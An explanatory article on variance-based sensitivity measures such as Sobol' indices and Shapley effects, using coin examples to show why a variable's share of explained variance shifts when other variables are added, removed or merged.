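# Why variance-based explanations of a model's output change when explanatory variables are added or removed

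## How variance-based explanations divide up a model's output

Variance-based explanations are statistical methods for measuring how much each input of a model matters to its output. The model might be a simulator of river floods with eight uncertain inputs, or a neural network that labels photographs. The analyst varies the inputs at random, records how much the output varies, and credits each input with a share of that variation. Engineers call this global sensitivity analysis. It is "global" because it covers the whole range of settings, whereas a local analysis measures the slope of the output at one setting.

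A variable's share of the variance can depend on which other variables the analyst includes. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, constructed a case in which the same variable explains nothing in one analysis and everything in another. This happens because of how the shares are calculated, most of which can be shown with two coins.

The output, Y, is the quantity to explain. An explanatory variable is any variable the analyst includes to account for variation in Y, and the included set contains all of these variables. A fair coin variable equals +1 or −1, each with probability one half.

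### Variance and explained variance

Take two independent fair coin variables, A and B, and let Y = 2A + B + AB. There are four equally likely cases:

| A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 |

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. Here the mean is 0, so the variance is (16 + 0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 6.

Now suppose someone learns A but not B. The conditional expectation E[Y | A] is the average of Y over the cases that share the known value of A: it is 2 when A = +1 and −2 when A = −1. No other prediction from A alone has a smaller average squared error. The prediction itself varies, with variance 4. Some uncertainty remains: if A = +1, then Y is still either 4 or 0 (variance 4), and if A = −1, then Y is −2 for certain (variance 0), which makes 2 on average. The two parts, 4 and 2, add up to the full 6. That is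 no accident of the example. The law of total variance guarantees it for any output with finite variance:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | A]) + E[Var(Y | A)].

The first term is the part of the variance that A predicts. Dividing it by the whole gives the explained variance of A, and the same recipe works for any set S of explanatory variables:

v(S) = Var(E[Y | variables in S]) / Var(Y).

In the example, v({A}) = 4/6, v({B}) = 1/6 and v({A, B}) = 1, while the empty set explains 0. Owen (2016), in *Sobol' Indices*, likens these ratios to R², the proportion of variance that a regression explains. Unlike R², v(S) does not require the relationship to have a particular shape, such as a straight line.

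Explained variance always lies between 0 and 1. Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2026) proved in *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* that it is 1 exactly when the variables in S determine Y, and 0 exactly when the conditional mean of Y is the same whatever values those variables take. The condition for 0 is weaker than independence. Without the term 2A, the example becomes Y = B + AB. The output is then always 0 when A = −1, and either 2 or −2 when A = +1. A therefore affects Y, but the mean of Y is 0 in both cases, so A's explained variance is 0.

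### Why the pieces add up

Knowing v(S) for every set S does not by itself divide the output among the variables. In the example, A alone explains 4/6 of the variance and B alone explains 1/6, which leaves 1/6 that neither explains alone. Functional ANOVA identifies the source of this remaining variance.

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) goes back, according to Owen, to a 1923 study by Fisher and Mackenzie of how potato varieties respond to manure. Owen illustrates it with made-up yields for four varieties under three fertilisers. The overall average is 123.0 kilograms. The third fertiliser raises the yield by 19.4 on average, and the fourth variety raises it by 13.3. Together, these figures predict a yield of 155.7 for the fourth variety under the third fertiliser, but the yield in the table is 145.0. The shortfall of 10.7 is an interaction, an effect of the combination that neither the fertiliser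 nor the variety accounts for separately.

Functional ANOVA does the same to a function instead of a table. If Y = f(W₁, …, W_K) and the explanatory variables are independent, then f splits into a constant, one main effect for each variable, one interaction for each pair, and so on up to a single term that involves everything. The recipe runs from small sets to large:

f_S = E[Y | variables in S] − (the constant and all the pieces for smaller sets inside S).

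For the coins, the constant is 0. The main effect of A is E[Y | A] = 2A, the main effect of B is E[Y | B] = B, and the interaction is the remainder, AB. These are the three terms in the formula for Y. Their variances are 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 6.

Variances do not usually add up like this, so it is worth seeing why they do here. By construction, each piece averages to zero over any one of its own variables while the others stay put. Now take two different pieces and multiply them. At least one variable appears in one piece and not in the other, and because the variables are independent, one can average over that variable first, which wipes out the product. With the coins, for instance, 2A times AB is 2B, since A² is always 1, and 2B averages to zero. So when Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, square both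 sides of the decomposition, subtract the squared constant and take averages, every cross term drops out. What survives is

Var(Y) = the sum of σ²_S over all non-empty sets S,

where σ²_S is the variance of the piece f_S. It follows that v(S) is the sum of the σ² terms for S and for every non-empty set inside S, divided by Var(Y).

The decomposition is usually credited to both Hoeffding and Sobol', who reached it separately. *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (Hoeffding, 1948) studied the variance of a class of averages rather than computer models. *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol', 1990; English version 1993) turned the decomposition into a practical method for measuring sensitivity. Owen describes Hoeffding's approach as analysis, which breaks the function into pieces, and Sobol's as synthesis, which builds the pieces up from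 simple standard functions.

The whole argument depends on the variables being independent, and Gao and Zhao list this requirement among the method's main limitations. The shares also depend on the range the analyst gives each variable. If A could only be +½ or −½, the three variances would become 1, 1 and ¼, and A's main effect would fall from two thirds of the total to four ninths, even though the formula for Y had not changed.

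### First-order index, total index and Shapley effect

A function of K variables has 2^K − 1 pieces, which is three for the coins but 1,023 for ten variables. So many pieces are hard to read, so analysts usually want one number per variable. The difficulty is deciding how those numbers should account for the interactions.

The first-order index, v({k}), is the share of the variance that variable k predicts alone, so it leaves out interactions. The total index, v(all) − v(all but k), counts them in full. It is the drop in the predictable share when k is removed and the other included variables are kept. When the variables are independent and determine the output, the total index equals the sum of every piece that involves k, divided by Var(Y). It is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6 for A and 1 − 4/6 = 2/6 for B. Many papers call both quantities Sobol' indices. Gao and Zhao call them the lower and upper index,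 and give a set of axioms that only the upper index satisfies.

The coins' first-order indices sum to 5/6 because they leave out the interaction AB, and their total indices sum to 7/6 because they count it twice, once for A and once for B. Neither set therefore divides the variance exactly. In general, when the variables are independent, first-order indices sum to at most 1 and total indices to at least 1 (Goda, 2020, *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*).

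The share of variance that first-order indices leave out depends on the model. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, works through a product of eight factors, two of them important and six not. The first-order indices are 0.329 for each important variable and 0.021 for each of the others. They sum to about 0.78, so interactions account for more than a fifth of the variance. That share can be much larger. Sobol′ imagines a problem in which two inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements and the output depends mostly on compounds that contain both. Each element alone would then predict little, and a ranking by first-order index would miss them.

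The total index is the safer guide to which variables an analyst can ignore. If it is zero, the function does not depend on the variable. If it is small, the analyst can freeze the variable at some value and lose little accuracy. Sobol′ showed that if the value is picked at random, the chance is at least one half that the average squared error, as a fraction of Var(Y), is less than three times the total index. In the example, freezing B at +1 replaces Y with 3A + 1. The average squared error is then 4, or 4/6 of the variance, which is twice B's total index of 2/6.

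The Shapley effect divides the interactions among the variables. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. In Owen's example, each of three members would earn 4 million Swiss francs alone, the pairs would earn 9, 10 and 11 million, and all three would earn 15 million together. The rule adds the members one at a time, credits each with the increase in earnings when they join, and averages those credits over all six possible orders. The member in the two lower-earning pairs gets 4.5 million, and the others get 5 and 5.5 million. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that pays out exactly the total, gives nothing to a member who never adds anything, treats interchangeable members alike, and gives each member the sum of their separate shares when two such games are combined into one.

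To apply the rule to a model, let the explanatory variables be the team and let v(S) be what the subset S earns. The Shapley effect of variable k is then

φ_k = (1/K) · Σ_S [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)] / C(K − 1, |S|),

where S runs over all subsets that leave k out, |S| is the number of variables in S, and C(K − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of that size. With two coins there are only two orders. If A enters first it gains 4/6, and if it enters second it gains 5/6, so its Shapley effect is 0.75. B gains 1/6 or 2/6, and gets 0.25.

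| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 4/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Total index | 5/6 | 2/6 | 7/6 |
| Shapley effect | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

When the variables are independent, dividing each interaction equally among the variables in it is a simpler way to compute Shapley effects. A's effect is its own 4 plus half of the 1 that belongs to AB, or 4.5 out of 6. In this case, a Shapley effect therefore always lies between the first-order and the total index. Owen proposed the measure in 2014, and Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) named it in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*.

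Owen considers this allocation more reasonable, and its shares are the easiest to chart because they sum to 1. However, the Shapley effects alone don't show whether B acts on its own or partly through an interaction with A. The output √3·A + B has no interaction, yet its Shapley effects are also 0.75 and 0.25. Comparing the first-order and total indices does reveal the difference, since a gap between a variable's two indices means that it takes part in an interaction.

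For example, Francom and Nachtsheim analyzed a simulator of material strength that has ten uncertain inputs. One input explains about 70 percent of the variance in stress by itself, and two others explain about 10 and 5 percent. The dominant input's interactions with those two explain another 6 and 3 percent. Two other inputs have no visible main effect.

### Pick-freeze: getting the indices by rerunning the model

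Nobody can write down the pieces f_S for a large simulator or a neural network. Fortunately the indices do not require them. The total index comes out of a simple experiment that goes by the name of pick-freeze:

1. Draw a random value for every explanatory variable and run the model.
2. Pick a fresh, independent value for variable k, freeze all the others, and run the model again.
3. Square the change in the output and halve it.
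4. Repeat many times, take the average, and divide by Var(Y).

We find A's total index by redrawing A while holding B fixed. If B is +1, the output stays the same half the time and otherwise moves between 4 and −2, a squared change of 36. If B is −1, the output stays the same half the time and otherwise moves between 0 and −2, a squared change of 4. The average squared change, including the draws that leave the output the same, is 10. Half of that is 5, and dividing by the output variance of 6 gives A a total index of 5/6. Redrawing B changes the output only when A is +1, and then only between 4 and 0, so the average squared change is 4. Half of that is 2, which gives B a total index of 2/6.

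The average squared difference is halved because, with the other variables held fixed, the two runs are independent draws from the same distribution, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. Half of it is therefore the variance that remains when every variable except k is known. Averaging that variance over the values of the fixed variables gives the numerator of the total index.

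The reverse experiment gives the first-order index. The model runs twice with the same value of A, but every other variable is redrawn for the second run. The index is the average product of the two outputs minus the squared mean output. Because the runs share only A, anything their outputs have in common must come from A. For the coins, this gives the correct value of 4.

Computing Shapley effects directly requires many more calculations, because the formula runs over every subset of the variables. Goda's method avoids going through every subset when the variables are independent. It draws two complete settings of the inputs and a random order, switches the variables one at a time from the first setting to the second, and credits each variable according to how the output changes when it is switched. Each repetition takes K + 1 model runs and gives all K effects together.

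The calculation can still require many simulator runs. Francom and Nachtsheim used two million to get a reference answer, then matched it with only a thousand by fitting a fast statistical approximation of the simulator to those thousand runs and analysing the approximation.

Pick-freeze also requires rerunning the model with settings the analyst chooses, which is impossible with only a table of past observations. Chatterjee and colleagues estimate explained variance from such a table by pairing each observation with its nearest neighbours, the observations whose explanatory variables are most similar. A near neighbour roughly substitutes for a second run with those variables frozen.

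### Where analysts use these measures

Engineering simulators are still the most natural application of the method. In *Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026), engineers used 20,000 model runs to estimate total indices for 18 uncertain inputs to a satellite design and find the inputs they could safely ignore. Economists who value flexible investments also use Sobol' indices, and according to the review *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), they use no other global method of this kind. Machine learning researchers have adopted the measures too. In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Xiao (2025) extended the calculation to neural networks with more than 10,000 inputs.

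For image classifiers, the variables often control whole regions of a picture rather than single pixels. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, divide a picture into regions and draw a random number for each, which sets how far that region fades towards a plain background. They run the classifier on many masked copies and compute the total index of each region's number, which gives a heat map of the picture. Because they draw the numbers themselves, they can make them independent. Comparing the two kinds of index showed that, in a photograph of a lynx, one region mattered mainly in combination with an eye.

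It is less clear whether such maps help people. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that heat-map methods were enough for real users to spot biases in simple settings, but did little to help them understand a model in complex ones.

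## What it means for an explanation to stay consistent when variables are added or removed

For the output Y = 2A + B + AB, coin A has a total index of 5/6 and a Shapley effect of 3/4 when the analysis includes both A and B. If the analyst leaves B out, perhaps because nobody recorded it, A is the only variable left, and its total index and Shapley effect both equal the explained variance v({A}) − v(∅) = 4/6. Both values fall even though B still varies and A and B affect Y as before.

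Consistency is the property that would rule this out. Fix the output Y, and fix the joint distribution of Y and every candidate variable, including the ones the analyst leaves out. Let s_k(S) be variable k's share when the included set is S. A measure is consistent if

s_k(S) = s_k(T) for every variable k and all included sets S and T that contain k.

In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) formally define eliminating variables as deleting them from the list while v(S) stays the same for every set S of the remaining variables. Their axiom is weaker than consistency. Elimination can lower a remaining variable's share, because some variables predict well only in combination with others, but it can never raise it. Their measure is the largest gain in v that a variable brings when it joins any set of the others. For A, this is 5/6 with B in the analysis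 and 4/6 without it, which satisfies their axiom but isn't consistent.

### Other meanings of the word, and other reasons for shares to move

Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it gets as close as desired to the true value as the sample grows. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (Zhang and Gao, 2025) covers estimators and confidence intervals for causal versions of these shares. But better estimation doesn't help here. With plenty of data, a good estimator would find 5/6 from A, B and Y, and 4/6 from A and Y, and more data would only make that gap clearer.

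SHAP, a popular method that applies Shapley's rule to a single prediction, has its own consistency axiom. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) say roughly that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's attribution must not fall. The axiom covers changes to the model while the list of inputs stays the same. Game theorists call this property monotonicity, according to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019).

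Game theorists also use "consistency" for a different property, which is easy to confuse with the one defined above. Once some players' payoffs are settled and those players step aside, the rule must give everyone else the same payoffs in a reduced game as it did in the original. *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (2025) uses a reduced game that nullifies the contributions of the players who stepped aside. Elimination, by contrast, leaves v(S) unchanged for every remaining coalition S.

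Shares can also change when the included variables stay the same. Exact SHAP values take too long to compute for most models, so the software relies on random samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained one loan refusal twice, using the same trained model and the same applicant. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. They also retrained models on the same features from different random seeds. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than SHAP's random sampling did on smaller datasets, and less on larger ones. Attributing a shift to a change in the included variables therefore requires first measuring how much the shares vary when those variables stay the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*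 (2026) measures this variation for SHAP and for LIME, a method that approximates the model near one case with a simpler model.

Part of that sampling supplies replacement values for the features a calculation leaves out. SHAP usually takes these values from a background dataset, and a different background defines a different v, so even exact computation would give different attributions. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) avoids the global background by drawing replacement values from close to the case being explained. Choosing a background, like choosing whether A ranges over ±1 or ±½, changes the distribution but not the list of variables.

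Recoding a variable differs from adding or removing one. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, grouped ages into 12 bands without changing the classifier. In one person's explanation, age dropped from first to fifth in importance. Banding discards information about age, so in effect it replaces one variable with another.

Retraining on different features is the hardest case to classify. A bank that removes age from its credit model and retrains it has a new function with new predictions. If Y is the model's prediction, Y has changed, and there is no reason to expect the shares to stay the same. But if Y is something in the world, such as whether a borrower repays, retraining may just be a way to estimate v(S), in which the analyst fits a predictor to each set of variables and compares the errors. *A Principled Approach for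 Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) recommends defining the share first, without reference to any fitted model, and then choosing how to estimate it. That makes it much easier to tell whether retraining has changed Y or is only a way to estimate v(S).

### Six changes to the included set

The table shows how different changes affect one variable's share. A, B, C and N are independent fair coins, and M = A + N. An arrow marks a share that changes.

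| Change to the included set | Output | Share of | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} gains an unused coin C | 2A + B + AB | A | 4/6 | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| {A} gains an exact copy of A | A | A | 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1/2 |
| {A} gains an intermediate step M | M | A | 1/2 | 1/2 → 0 | 1/2 → 1/4 |
| {M} gains a cause A | M | M | 1 | 1 → 1/2 | 1 → 3/4 |
| {A, B} loses the interaction partner B | AB | A | 0 | 1 → 0 | 1/2 → 0 |
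| {A, B, C} becomes {A, (B, C)} | ABC | A | 0 | 1 | 1/3 → 1/2 |

The unused coin C adds nothing to v(S) for any set S, which makes it a null player in game theory. Removing a null player leaves every other player's Shapley value unchanged, a property that *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) calls Null Player Out. C's status as a null player relies on its being independent of the other coins. An unused variable that is correlated with a used one helps to predict Y, so it can be assigned some of the credit.

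Some measures give a limited guarantee even then. In *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, Cho and Joseph (2026) study a relative of the Shapley effect that weights the orders of entry unequally. They prove that its shares stay the same when the analyst drops variables that are not needed, given the others, to predict the mean of Y. The proof assumes that only one smallest set of variables predicts as well as the full set, and exact copies would violate this assumption. The proof also does not cover dropping a variable that Y depends on.

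To illustrate the intermediate step, let A be a thermostat setting, N the weather, M the room temperature and Y the reading on a perfect thermometer. The setting alone explains half the variance of the reading. Once the analyst includes the room temperature, the setting's total index falls to 0 because it doesn't explain any further variance, even though the thermostat still heats the room. If the analyst instead starts with the room temperature and adds the setting, the temperature's total index falls from 1 to 1/2, because the setting already predicts half of the variance.

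### Why the first-order index never moves

The first-order index can never have arrows in the table because it is v({k}), which involves no explanatory variable except k. The same is true of a correlation coefficient, or of anything else computed from one variable and Y alone. Catav and colleagues mention that such scores are common in studies that scan the genome for links to a disease. If a laboratory later measures another gene, the existing scores don't change.

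However, the first-order indices don't always add up to v of the included set, and no consistent measure can do so for every output. If one did, A's share would have to be v({A}) when A is the only included variable. Consistency would then keep A's share at v({A}) in every larger set, and B's at v({B}). But for Y = 2A + B + AB, those shares sum to 5/6 rather than 1. The Shapley effects always add up, so they must be inconsistent.

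### The hidden partner

An example from Gao and Zhao shows a more serious problem. In it, Y = AB, where A and B are independent fair coins with values +1 and −1, and neither affects the other. Y equals B when A = +1 and −B when A = −1, and in both cases Y is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Learning A therefore reveals nothing about Y, and A's first-order index is 0. Yet changing A while holding B fixed always flips the sign of Y.

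Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and is on when the two switches match. Flipping either switch always changes the lamp, but if people leave both switches in random positions, the position of one gives no clue to whether the lamp is on. Someone who had never seen the upstairs switch could still learn what the downstairs one does by flipping it, but not by studying a log of only the downstairs switch and the lamp. No statistic computed from that log would help, because the switch's position and the lamp's state are statistically independent, and the log would look the same if the downstairs switch were disconnected.

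With B in the analysis, the total index shows A's influence. Redrawing A with B fixed flips Y half the time, and each flip is a squared change of 4, so the average squared change is 2. Half of that is 1, and Var(Y) is also 1, so A's total index is 1. Without B, A's total index is v({A}) − v(∅) = 0. The total index therefore shows A's influence only if the analyst already knows to include B. The problem gets worse when more variables interact. If Y is the product of ten coins, any nine of them together explain none of Y's variance, so leaving out one coin reduces the total index of each of the others from 1 to 0.

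Most outputs are less extreme than this. When all the candidate variables are independent, dropping one lowers another's total index by the variance of the pieces that contain both, divided by Var(Y). For 2A + B + AB, the only such piece is AB, so dropping either variable lowers the other's total index by 1/6 and its Shapley effect by 1/12. The Shapley effects fall equally because, as Myerson showed in 1980, removing one player changes another's Shapley value by the same amount as the reverse removal would. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (2025) recounts that the Shapley value is the only rule that has this property and also distributes exactly the total.

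When the candidate variables are mutually independent, a variable's total index therefore changes only when the analyst adds or drops another variable it interacts with. Pairwise independence isn't enough, since every pair is independent in Gao and Zhao's three-coin case, where one coin explains nothing or everything.

### Merging variables

Now let Y = ABC, and suppose the analyst treats B and C as a single variable with four possible values, one for each combination. This loses no information. A's total index is v(all) − v(B and C) = 1 − 0 = 1, whether B and C count as two variables or one. Regrouping the other variables never changes a total index, even when they are correlated, because v depends only on the information the variables jointly provide.

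The Shapley effect also depends on how many variables are needed together to explain the variance. With three coins, A raises the explained variance only if it enters last, after B and C. That happens in two of the six orders, so A's Shapley effect is 1/3. After B and C are merged into one variable, there are only two orders. A enters last in one of them, so its Shapley effect rises to 1/2.

The merged variable gets the other half, although B and C together had 2/3 when they were separate. According to *groupShapley* (2021), the sum of the members' Shapley values does not generally equal the group's own Shapley value. In the terms of *The Shapley group value* (2014), this is because players who act as a unit are playing a different game.

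An analyst can therefore change a variable's Shapley effect by merging or separating other variables. If electricity demand depends on an interaction between temperature, month and hour, temperature may get a larger share when month and hour are combined into one "time" variable than when they are separate. Merging is sometimes justified. For example, Zhang and Gao's method requires independent factors, so they suggest treating a block of dependent variables as one combined factor. With Shapley effects, merging the block could also change the shares of variables outside it.

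## A three-coin example in which one variable explains nothing or everything

A variable's share can change with the choice of included variables even when those variables account for all of Y. In the hidden-partner example, Y = AB and the analysis includes only A, so the change could be attributed to the missing variable. Gao and Zhao constructed a second example, with three coins and two rival analyses, in which no variable is missing. In both analyses the included variables are independent and determine Y completely, so functional ANOVA applies. Yet the same coin has a total index of 0 in one analysis and 1 in the other.

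### The coins and the output

Let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be fair coin variables whose product is always 1. Once two of them have landed, the third must equal their product, because no other value would make all three multiply to 1. The output is Y = W₂. But W₂ = W₁W₃, so it is just as true that Y = W₁W₃. There are four equally likely cases:

| W₁ | W₂ | W₃ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
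| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Any two of the three coins show each combination of signs exactly once across the four possible outcomes, so any two are independent. The three coins together are dependent because four of the eight combinations of three signs never occur.

Cryptographers use the same arithmetic in the one-time pad. Let W₂ be one bit of a message and W₁ a random key, and let the sender multiply them to get the encrypted bit W₃. Someone who has only the encrypted bit or only the key learns nothing about the message, but someone who has both can multiply them to recover it. If Y is the message, the key adds nothing to the explanation of Y when the message is already known, but explains Y completely when only the encrypted bit is known.

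### Working out the shares

All the measures start from the explained variance v(S). W₁ alone explains nothing, because Y is +1 in one of the two cases with W₁ = +1 and −1 in the other, and the same is true for W₁ = −1. W₃ alone also explains nothing. W₂ explains everything because it equals Y, and W₁ and W₃ together explain everything too. So v is 0 for {W₁} and {W₃}, and 1 for {W₂} and every set of two or three coins.

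W₁'s first-order index is v({W₁}) = 0 in every analysis. Its total index is v of the included set minus v of that set without W₁:

- {W₁}: v({W₁}) − v(∅) = 0 − 0 = 0
- {W₁, W₂}: v({W₁, W₂}) − v({W₂}) = 1 − 1 = 0
- {W₁, W₃}: v({W₁, W₃}) − v({W₃}) = 1 − 0 = 1
- {W₁, W₂, W₃}: v({W₁, W₂, W₃}) − v({W₂, W₃}) = 1 − 1 = 0

Owen and Prieur (2016) show in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that when the included set has two variables that together determine Y, the Shapley effect of each is half of 1 + (its own explained variance) − (the other variable's). For W₁ this gives ½(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 alongside W₂, and ½(1 + 0 − 0) = ½ alongside W₃. When all three coins are included, they can enter in six orders. W₁ raises the explained variance only if W₃ is already in and W₂ is not, which happens only in the order W₃, W₁, W₂, so its Shapley effect is 1/6. W₃ also gets 1/6, and W₂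 gets 4/6.

The last column of the table shows the measure Catav and colleagues proposed, which is the largest gain from adding a variable to any set of the others.

| Included set | First-order index of W₁ | Total index of W₁ | Shapley effect of W₁ | Largest gain from W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {W₁} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {W₁, W₂} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {W₁, W₃} | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| {W₁, W₂, W₃} | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |

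If an analyst starts with W₁, then adds W₃ and then W₂, the total index of W₁ goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Its largest gain can't fall when variables are added, so it stays at 1 even after W₂ makes the other two coins unnecessary for prediction.

The two middle rows matter most. Functional ANOVA attributes all the variance to the main effect of W₂ when the variables are {W₁, W₂}, but to the interaction when they are {W₁, W₃}. Both analyses are correct and explain all the variance.

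Choosing a different summary of the ANOVA pieces does little to solve this problem. Gao and Zhao prove that, for independent variables, four measures describe the same probability distribution: the pieces themselves, the lower index, the upper index and superset importance (the sum of all the pieces that involve a given set of variables). That distribution records how much of Y is due to each variable on its own and how much to each combination. Replacing W₂ with W₃ in the three-coin example moves the whole distribution from "W₂ alone" to "W₁ and W₃ together".

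The problem also arises with a measure that isn't based on variance. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues, 2023) measures how far the distribution of Y shifts, on average, when a set of variables becomes known. It scales this shift to run from 0 to 1, then applies Shapley's rule. For the three coins, the scaled shift equals v for every set, so W₁ gets the same 0, 0, 1/2 and 1/6.

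Cho and Joseph build on proportional marginal effects, a relative of the Shapley effect. These are a harder test because they are designed to give no credit to variables that merely correlate with useful ones. In one of Cho and Joseph's examples, an input has a coefficient of only 0.001 but a correlation of 0.9 with an important input. Its Shapley effect is about 0.2, and its proportional marginal effect is about 0.0000005. Yet for the coins, W₁'s share is 0 alongside W₂, 1/2 alongside W₃, and 0 when all three are present. Cho and Joseph's guarantee of stable shares does not cover this case, because it allows only one set that predicts as well as all the variables together and has no unnecessary members, and both {W₂} and {W₁, W₃} meet that description.

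### The relation between the coins need not be exact

Real variables seldom obey a rule like "the product is always 1". Suppose instead that we set W₃ to W₁W₂ and then reverse its sign with probability q. The output is still W₂.

W₁ alone still says nothing about Y, and neither does W₃, because W₁ scrambles it as thoroughly as before. Together they are now a good guide and not a perfect one. The product W₁W₃ equals Y with probability 1 − q and −Y with probability q, so the best prediction of Y is

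E[Y | W₁, W₃] = (1 − q)·W₁W₃ − q·W₁W₃ = (1 − 2q)·W₁W₃.

W₁W₃ is a fair coin variable with variance 1, so the variance of the prediction is (1 − 2q)². This is the increase in explained variance when W₁ is added to W₃. With one reversal in ten (q = 0.1), the increase is 0.8² = 0.64, so W₁ has a total index of 0.64 and a Shapley effect of 0.32 in {W₁, W₃}. Both are still 0 in {W₁, W₂}. With one reversal in four (q = 0.25), the increase is 0.25. It is zero only at q = 1/2, when W₃ is unrelated to the other coins.

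The noisy version also shows that the gap between 0 and 0.64 does not require "holes", which are combinations of values that never occur even though each value occurs separately. Owen and Prieur warn about distributions with holes. Pick-freeze fails on them because, in the exact three-coin example, W₃ cannot change once W₁ and W₂ are frozen. A well-known extension of functional ANOVA to dependent variables also fails, because it assumes there are no holes. The exact example has four holes, but the noisy version at q = 0.1 has none, since four combinations have probability 0.225 each and the other four have probability 0.025 each.

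Cho and Joseph's assumption holds in the noisy version too, because {W₂} is now the only set that predicts as well as all three coins and would predict worse if any coin were removed. But their guarantee then covers only analyses that include W₂. It doesn't apply to an analyst who has W₁ and W₃ but doesn't know about W₂, and W₁'s proportional marginal effect in that analysis is still 1/2.

Less artificial variables can produce the same pattern. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, imagine that smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum, while doctors recommend gum for earache. A researcher who tries to predict cancer from earache alone finds that earache has no importance. If the researcher adds gum, earache becomes informative, because a gum chewer without an earache is more likely to smoke than one with an earache. If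 the researcher could also record smoking, earache would again add nothing. Earache corresponds to W₁, smoking to W₂ and gum to W₃, although gum, unlike W₃, has some predictive value by itself.

### Four premises that cannot all hold

Could a cleverer formula give W₁ one sensible share in all four analyses? Gao and Zhao leave the coins as an example, but the example also yields a general argument that the answer is no. The following version is a reconstruction and not their own wording. It takes four premises about the share a measure gives to a variable:

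- Distribution only: the share depends on nothing except the joint distribution of the included variables and Y.
- Nothing for unused variables: if Y comes entirely from the other included variables, and the variable is independent of them, its share is 0.
- Something for needed variables: if Y comes from the included variables, and prediction fails when one of them is missing, that variable's share is above 0.
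- Consistency: the share is the same in every included set.

Each looks reasonable by itself. The conflict is easier to see with two machines, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder tosses W₁ and W₂, displays W₂ as its output Y, and prints W₃ = W₁W₂ on a slip of paper. The decoder tosses W₁ and W₃, displays their product as Y, and prints a copy of Y on a slip as W₂. Over a long run, both machines produce the four cases in the first table equally often, so nobody could tell their records apart.

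When the included set is {W₁, W₂}, the encoder's output comes from W₂, and W₁ is independent of W₂, so W₁ is an unused variable and its share is 0. By consistency, W₁'s share for the encoder is also 0 in the set {W₁, W₃}. The decoder's W₁, W₃ and Y have the same joint distribution as the encoder's, so a measure that uses only the distribution must also give W₁ a share of 0 for the decoder in {W₁, W₃}. But the decoder makes Y from W₁ and W₃, and without W₁ nobody can predict Y better than by guessing, so W₁ is a needed variable and its share must be above 0. The share cannot be both 0 and above 0, so at least one premise must be dropped.

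Nothing in the argument mentions variance, or Shapley's rule, or any other formula. It applies to measures that no one has invented yet.

Part of the difficulty is that "unimportant" has several meanings. *Null importance* (2026) separates functional, statistical, risk-based and causal meanings, according to what should stay the same when someone removes or changes a feature. W₁ is unimportant in the marginal statistical sense because it is independent of Y. In the conditional sense, it is unimportant given W₂ but not given W₃. In the functional sense, its importance depends on whether one writes Y as W₂ or as W₁W₃. The premises about unused and needed variables rely on formulas for Y that fit the data equally well.

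Two published theorems about feature importance resemble the three-coin result but concern different conflicts. Harel and colleagues prove that Catav and colleagues' score for a whole dataset cannot always equal the average of its scores for individual cases, because the maximum of an average can differ from the average of the maximums. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), whose core result has a computer-checked proof, shows that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models rank those features differently. The three-coin argument, by contrast, needs no trained models, and the two variables in each of its analyses are uncorrelated.

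### What each measure gives up

The total index, the Shapley effect, the largest gain, proportional marginal effects and the score of Pries and colleagues all lack consistency. Pries and colleagues list among their method's properties that adding a feature can raise or lower another feature's share, and they advise users to bear this in mind. They also distinguish a variable that is independent of Y from one that is "null-independent", meaning that it adds nothing to any set of the other included variables. W₁ is always independent of Y, but whether it is null-independent depends on which other variables are included: it is in {W₁, W₂} but not in {W₁, W₃}.

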